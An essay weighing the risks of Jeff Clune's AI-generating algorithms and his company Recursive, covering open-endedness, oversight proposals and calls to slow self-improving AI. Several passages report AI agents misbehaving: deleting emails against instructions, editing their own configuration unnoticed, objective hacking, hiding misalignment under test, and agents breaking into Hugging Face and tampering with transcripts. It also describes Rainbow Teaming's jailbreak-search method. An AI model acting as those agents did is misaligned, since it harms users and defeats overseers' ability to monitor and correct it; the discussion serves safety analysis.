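Clune thinks building an AI piece by piece is safer, because its makers are more likely to understand what each part has learned and why. An AI-GA would probably produce a very large black box. People might eventually work out how it functioned, but that could take years, and understanding it matters most for safety when it first becomes powerful.

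Clune concedes that neural networks were already very hard to understand in 2019, and that larger ones with more interacting parts might become so opaque that any extra opacity from an AI-GA would make no practical difference. The manual path has since moved in that direction. The makers of a language model know how its parts connect, but they can't work out from that alone what the model has learned.

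Systems produced by this route may still be harder to inspect than those produced by the manual path. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that methods for looking inside neural networks often require manual work and suit particular architectures. Researchers would have to start again each time a search invented a new architecture. The Darwin Gödel Machine is easier to inspect in this respect because people can read the code it changes. The language model that writes the code remains opaque, but that model came from the manual path.

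### Suffering along the way

Clune's last concern is that artificial agents might have feelings once they are complex enough. He expected many readers to dismiss this as science fiction, and wrote that raising such ideas was risky for his career. Nobody knows how physical matter gives rise to feelings such as pain or the taste of chocolate, and he sees no good reason to assume that artificial agents will never have them. He thinks a simulation of a whole human brain and body, down to each subatomic particle, would probably feel what the person feels.

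Every route to general AI raises the question of whether an AI can suffer, but the problem specific to an AI-GA is that it might cause suffering before it succeeds. Evolution involved an untold amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and a process modelled on it might too, perhaps because suffering helps the process work. Clune asks, without answering, whether society should ban such algorithms and how it should weigh the suffering of virtual agents against the benefits of general AI.

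The brain simulation argument shows more about whether any artificial agent could feel than about whether the agents in an AI-GA would. The simulation copies everything about a person that might matter, while an evolved agent could be far simpler. But Clune's case for discussing the risk needs only a small probability. He compares the risk of dangerous AI or untold suffering to a 1% chance of an asteroid ending civilisation, which would be worth discussing long before anyone was sure it would happen. The concern about suffering applies most directly to the 2019 vision of large populations living in simulated worlds. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such population, so the question there is mainly whether language models can suffer.

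### Why one safety test would not be enough

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the fullest case by researchers outside Clune's group that open-ended systems carry special risks, although they thank Lehman for discussing the paper with them. They define an open-ended system by what happens to someone who watches it and tries to predict its next products. Let *L*(*t*, *s*) be the expected error when an observer who has seen everything up to time *t* predicts the product made at time *s*. The system must meet two conditions:

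- **Novelty:** for any times *t* < *t′*, there is some later time *t\** at which *L*(*t*, *t\**) > *L*(*t*, *t′*). If the observer stops learning, some later product will always be harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** for any times *t* < *t′* < *t\**, *L*(*t′*, *t\**) < *L*(*t*, *t\**). Watching for longer improves the prediction.

Random noise fails the learnability condition, because watching more of it doesn't help. A system that repeats itself fails the novelty condition.

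A safety test can therefore go out of date, because the system will later make things that today's tester would find harder to predict. Unpredictable products need not be harmful, though. The endless music-making algorithm that Clune imagined, for example, could satisfy both conditions, novelty and learnability. Sheth and colleagues accept that these conditions alone do not imply misalignment, so the definition explains why repeated testing is necessary but does not show that the tests will find anything bad.

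Sheth and colleagues also raise more practical concerns. Small early changes can have large later effects, which makes it hard to reproduce a result or work out what caused it. The search may also waste a lot of computation. FunSearch, a system that looks for new mathematical methods by writing programs, needed about a million attempts to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. When a language model judges what is interesting, as in OMNI, its judgments may not reflect people's values. Discoveries could also arrive faster than institutions can adapt to them. Sheth and colleagues illustrate, but do not prove, their claim that nobody can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once.

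They propose four kinds of remedy, which they describe as directions for research and not complete solutions:

- **Oversight:** cheap monitors check every product and pass doubtful ones to better monitors or to people. The monitors keep learning as the system changes.
- **Constraints:** the search stays close to behaviour that people already know is safe, observes some fixed rules, and limits how much more complex each product can be than the last.
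- **Adaptive alignment:** developers keep updating the signals that teach the system what people want.
- **Continuous evaluation:** testers attack the whole process while it runs, with tests that change along with it.

The constraints would be the easiest to understand, but they restrict the novelty that makes the search useful. Monitors that keep learning restrict novelty less, but someone then has to check whether they are still reliable.

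Supporters of open-ended AI accept much of this. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also think open-ended AI brings risks beyond those of foundation models. They say any open-ended system worth building must at least solve these problems.

### Do ordinary models have the same faults?

Some problems people feared from AI-GAs have already appeared in agents built on language models. Sheth and colleagues describe two incidents involving OpenClaw, software that runs such agents. In one, a user had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting in an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed it and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own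 configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both accounts are second-hand, from a news report and a web post, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

Sheth and colleagues present these incidents as early signs of what open-ended AI could do. The incidents are also evidence that the risks aren't unique to open-ended AI, because neither agent was searching endlessly for new things. The first simply lost an instruction. Objective hacking isn't unique to this route either, because although it occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent responsible ran on an ordinary language model.

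So the difference in risk looks smaller than it did in 2019, at least for systems that combine the two routes. Ordinary training still has an advantage over the original AI-GA idea, because language models learn from human writing and then from human feedback. This gives developers a more direct way to express what they want than setting the rules of a competition for survival. An AI-GA built from language models keeps some of that advantage. Clune's argument about values is strongest for an AI-GA that evolves its agents from nothing, because it would lack that advantage.

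The loops people have built so far also look little like the experiment that succeeds while its scientist is asleep. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Recursive's system both improved in steps, and repeated tests gave people a chance to see progress and stop. This makes a sudden start less likely in such systems, but it gives less protection against a change that nobody notices, because the tests measured task performance, and a system can get better at its tasks while its values get worse. The second OpenClaw agent changed gradually, yet nobody noticed for two weeks.

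Supervision also slows work down, as code review already does at Anthropic, so a company in a hurry has a reason to do less of it.

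## Why Clune pursues it anyway, and the objections

In the 2019 paper, Clune explains why he is publicising a route to general AI that he considers more dangerous than the usual one. He believes that new technology does more good than harm on balance, though he allows that this one could be an exception. He also thinks society will prepare better if it knows about the route and its risks. And he doubts that anyone could stop people from pursuing it. If this is the fastest path, he expects society to take it, because he struggles to think of a powerful technology that humanity didn't invent soon after becoming able to.

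Some "very intelligent people" disagreed with Clune's decision to publish. He says he respects their opinions, discussed the matter with them at length and did not find the choice easy, but he preferred a public discussion to leaving the subject a secret among a few experts. He doesn't name the critics or give their arguments. They may have worried that warning readers about the danger would also tell them about the method.

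Clune also goes beyond informing people by asking the field to shift a substantial amount of its research investment to AI-GAs. He calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs as well, ideally done by the people who build them. Still, wanting society to know about a risk is a poor reason to recruit more people to create it, even though it is a good reason to describe the risk.

### From describing the route to building it

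Clune returned to the risks in December 2022, when he discussed the safety problems inherent in these algorithms, and how to counter them, in the TWIML AI podcast episode *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune*. In 2024, he co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in *Science* led by Yoshua Bengio, which Clune describes as a call for humanity to make AI safety a priority. He has also argued that the most advanced models should be regulated and that democratic countries should work together on governing AI, and he has advised officials in the United States, Europe and Canada on the risks.

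Clune then helped to start Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive). The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) lists him among its eight founders. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, leads the company. In May 2026, it announced that it had raised more than $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The investors included Google's venture capital arm and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*. Recursive then had fewer than 30 employees and no product. In July, it signed a $410 million agreement with Amazon for computing power.

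Clune defends this decision in his 2026 essay on why he works on self-improving AI. He says he has thought about the question for over a decade and lost sleep over it, and he tells people who worry about safety that he is one of them. His assessment of the danger has changed little since 2019, but his conclusions have. In 2019, he thought people should know about the technology because someone would build it anyway. He still expects someone to build it, but now concludes that he should help build it well. He had also declined in 2019 to discuss whether anyone should create general AI, but he now argues that the benefits outweigh the risks. He adds that self-improving AI can make AI development safer, a reason he did not give for publishing in 2019.

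Clune co-founded Recursive and stands to gain if it succeeds, which readers may weigh when they consider his estimate of the benefits and risks. His stake doesn't refute the estimate, and he was already arguing that society would pursue this technology about seven years before the company existed.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

Clune begins with people who are suffering now, such as parents losing children to leukaemia. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, produce great abundance without destroying ecosystems, and give everyone a personal education at almost no cost. If he is right, delay also harms people, and anyone who refuses to build the technology has to justify that harm.

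But Clune gives no probabilities in the essay and doesn't explain how he weighed a cure for every disease against a small chance of human extinction. He mostly compares a world with superintelligence to a world without it. The more practical choice is between building it sooner and building it later, with more time to make it safe.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. On these figures, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. Some people close to the technology think the risk is large. Future of Life Institute's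 *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But nobody knows how much of that risk an extra year would remove, and it might remove none if nobody used the year for safety work.

The risk would also fall on everyone alive, including people who have no part in deciding to take it and will never own a share in an AI company. Clune could fairly answer that nobody has consulted the patients who would die during a delay either. He accepts that society would need to "completely rethink resource allocation" for the least well-off to benefit, so his estimate depends on political changes that no AI company controls.

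Clune has since co-authored a paper warning about those politics, with 21 others including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sudden acceleration could destroy the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. If AI does the work of government, anyone who wants to seize power needs fewer people to cooperate. A small group might then keep most of the abundance that Clune hopes for. The byline lists Clune's university and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, but not Recursive.

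### Would somebody build it anyway?

Clune's claim that self-improving AI is inevitable looks more plausible now than in 2019, because large laboratories are already using AI to speed up their research. The Next Web reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some system will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa considers even a slowdown impossible.

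However, people do sometimes hold back from what they could do. Scientists first cloned a mammal from an adult cell in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. This precedent is weak, though, because cloning people offers no great commercial or military advantage, while self-improving AI may offer both. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states halt dangerous advances, but keep today's safe applications, until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Their proposal gives governments terms they could agree on, but it can't show that rivals would accept them.

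Even if somebody will build self-improving AI eventually, it matters when and how. Chan and colleagues analyse what could happen once AI does all AI research. Each better system would add to the research workforce, but improvements would also become harder to find. A quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, expresses the balance:

- If *r* is below 1, progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same pace.
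- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

They cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates rest on limited data, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration.

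If the acceleration did happen, some defences would fall behind. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. More time beforehand would allow more preparation. So even an inevitable technology can arrive too soon, and Clune's premise is not a reason to hurry it.

Clune can consistently believe both that people will build this technology and that governments can influence how fast they do. But he then needs a separate argument for helping to speed it up. Recursive expressed confidence on its home page in May 2026 that it was "time to massively scale up" this kind of AI.

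### Does a careful builder replace a careless one?

A separate argument is that people who care about safety should do the work themselves. This is most convincing when a careful researcher takes a job that a careless one would otherwise have filled. It is less convincing as a reason for founding Recursive, which brought new money to self-improvement and gave the existing laboratories another competitor. The Next Web points out that no major laboratory had organised its whole business around recursive self-improvement.

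In Clune's defence, the investors might have backed somebody else. Tech.eu mentions two other new companies, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, that are looking for new ways to make AI more intelligent. A company with a few dozen employees may also have little effect on the pace of much larger laboratories.

That defence creates a problem for Clune, because a company too small to speed up the race may also be too small to make it safer. His argument works only if Recursive influences how others handle safety more than how fast they go. It could, for example, share good safety tests and keep its best training methods to itself. The first results it announced were all about performance.

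Competition can also weaken a careful builder's commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, says that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development, after years of warning about rapid progress. The institute is an opponent of the company, but if its accusation is fair, a founder's sincere concern for safety is weak evidence about what the company will do several years later.

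### Using open-ended search to find faults

Clune's newest argument is that the methods he considers dangerous can also make AI safer. He names three examples that he or others at Recursive have worked on: Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play. All three keep an archive of varied discoveries and build on it, much as POET did with obstacle courses.

Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. It archives them in a grid, with kinds of harm (such as fraud) along one side and styles of attack (such as role play) along the other.

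1. Take a prompt from the grid and choose a square to aim for.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to suit that square.
3. Give the new prompt to the model under test.
4. Have a judge, also a language model, compare the answer with the one that the square's current prompt produced. If the new answer is more harmful, the new prompt takes the square.

Developers can then train the model to refuse the prompts in the grid. Keeping a winning prompt in every square stops the search from settling on a single trick.

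Automated Capability Discovery, by Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Clune, tests a model without needing a list of harms. One model acts as a scientist and invents tasks, each with a way to score it. The model under test, which may be a copy of the scientist, attempts them. The scientist uses earlier tasks and results to try to propose something different. Over time, the results show what the model under test can do and where it unexpectedly fails.

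In Foundation Model Self-Play, by Aaron Dharna, Lu and Clune, language models write code for two opposing sides, and each side's code has to cope with the other's. In a safety experiment, one side tries to get a secret password out of a guarded language model, and the other writes better guards. This method comes closest to repairing faults as well as finding them, because the defenders respond to attacks that worked.

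These tools probably find more faults than people writing tests by hand would in the same time. But a repair may fix only the examples the search found. A model trained to refuse one prompt may still answer a reworded version, so developers have to attack the repaired model again, preferably with prompts and judges they didn't use in the repair.

Faults may remain after a search stops finding them. Suppose a grid covers ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. Rainbow Teaming could fill all hundred squares without revealing an eleventh kind of harm. Automated Capability Discovery could find that eleventh kind, but only if the scientist model generates a task that exposes it and scores the answer correctly.

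A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if people couldn't control them. The researcher expects that models will increasingly often seem aligned when they are not. "Almost nothing" may be too strong, since tests can still catch faults that a model doesn't know it has or can't hide. But the objection is serious for the faults that matter most, such as deception, and generating more tests of the same kind won't resolve it.

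Tests can themselves go wrong. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions, which investigators would need in order to find the fault.

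Another problem with using these methods to justify Recursive is that researchers built all three with existing language models before the company was founded. A laboratory can therefore use open-ended search for safety without building AI that improves itself. Clune's case would be stronger if self-improving testers kept ahead of the self-improving systems they test. They might, since Chan and colleagues expect that AI could speed up safety research too. But the same researchers warn that people who take less part in AI research could lose the expertise to notice when something is wrong.

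### Calls to slow down or stop

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is among the critics who would rule out Clune's whole project. He objects to AI that designs its own successors without people. In *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, he calls this "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He reasons that AI works much faster than people, so the process speeds up as AI takes over more of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, takes a milder view in the same report. He says people have used AI models for years to help write the code for the next ones, and that experiments in having AI train and improve AI have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

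Aguirre also heads the Future of Life Institute, so its statement of November 2026 isn't an independent opinion. In it, he calls on Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. The statement doesn't mention Clune or Recursive, but his objection would apply at least as directly to Recursive, whose main purpose is self-improvement.

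Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants limits but not necessarily a stop. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as writing in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In November, he proposed waiting before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which would give people time to examine each model. Aguirre, by contrast, doesn't want the next step taken at all.

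Even people who support slowing down can mean something quite modest. Dean Ball, who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted in Zvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Transparency has broader support. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers were split on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured transparency.

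In their September 2026 paper, Clune and his co-authors discuss a slowdown, which his essay doesn't. They ask policymakers to consider measures that could restrict companies like his, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, ways to verify agreements on the pace of progress, and the option to pause particular AI research workloads. GovAI's official summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, calls the first measure a "speed limit". Clune and his co-authors also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. Signing the paper commits Clune to taking these measures seriously, but not to supporting a halt or to slowing Recursive before a law requires it.

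Recursive's own promises are much less specific. On its home page at launch, the company promised to "prioritize safety" and to make sure its system helps humanity flourish. Clune adds in the essay that Recursive will expand its safety work as needed when the technology becomes more powerful. Neither document names a level of capability at which Recursive would stop, a test that a system must pass before it may improve itself further, or anyone outside the company who could order a halt.
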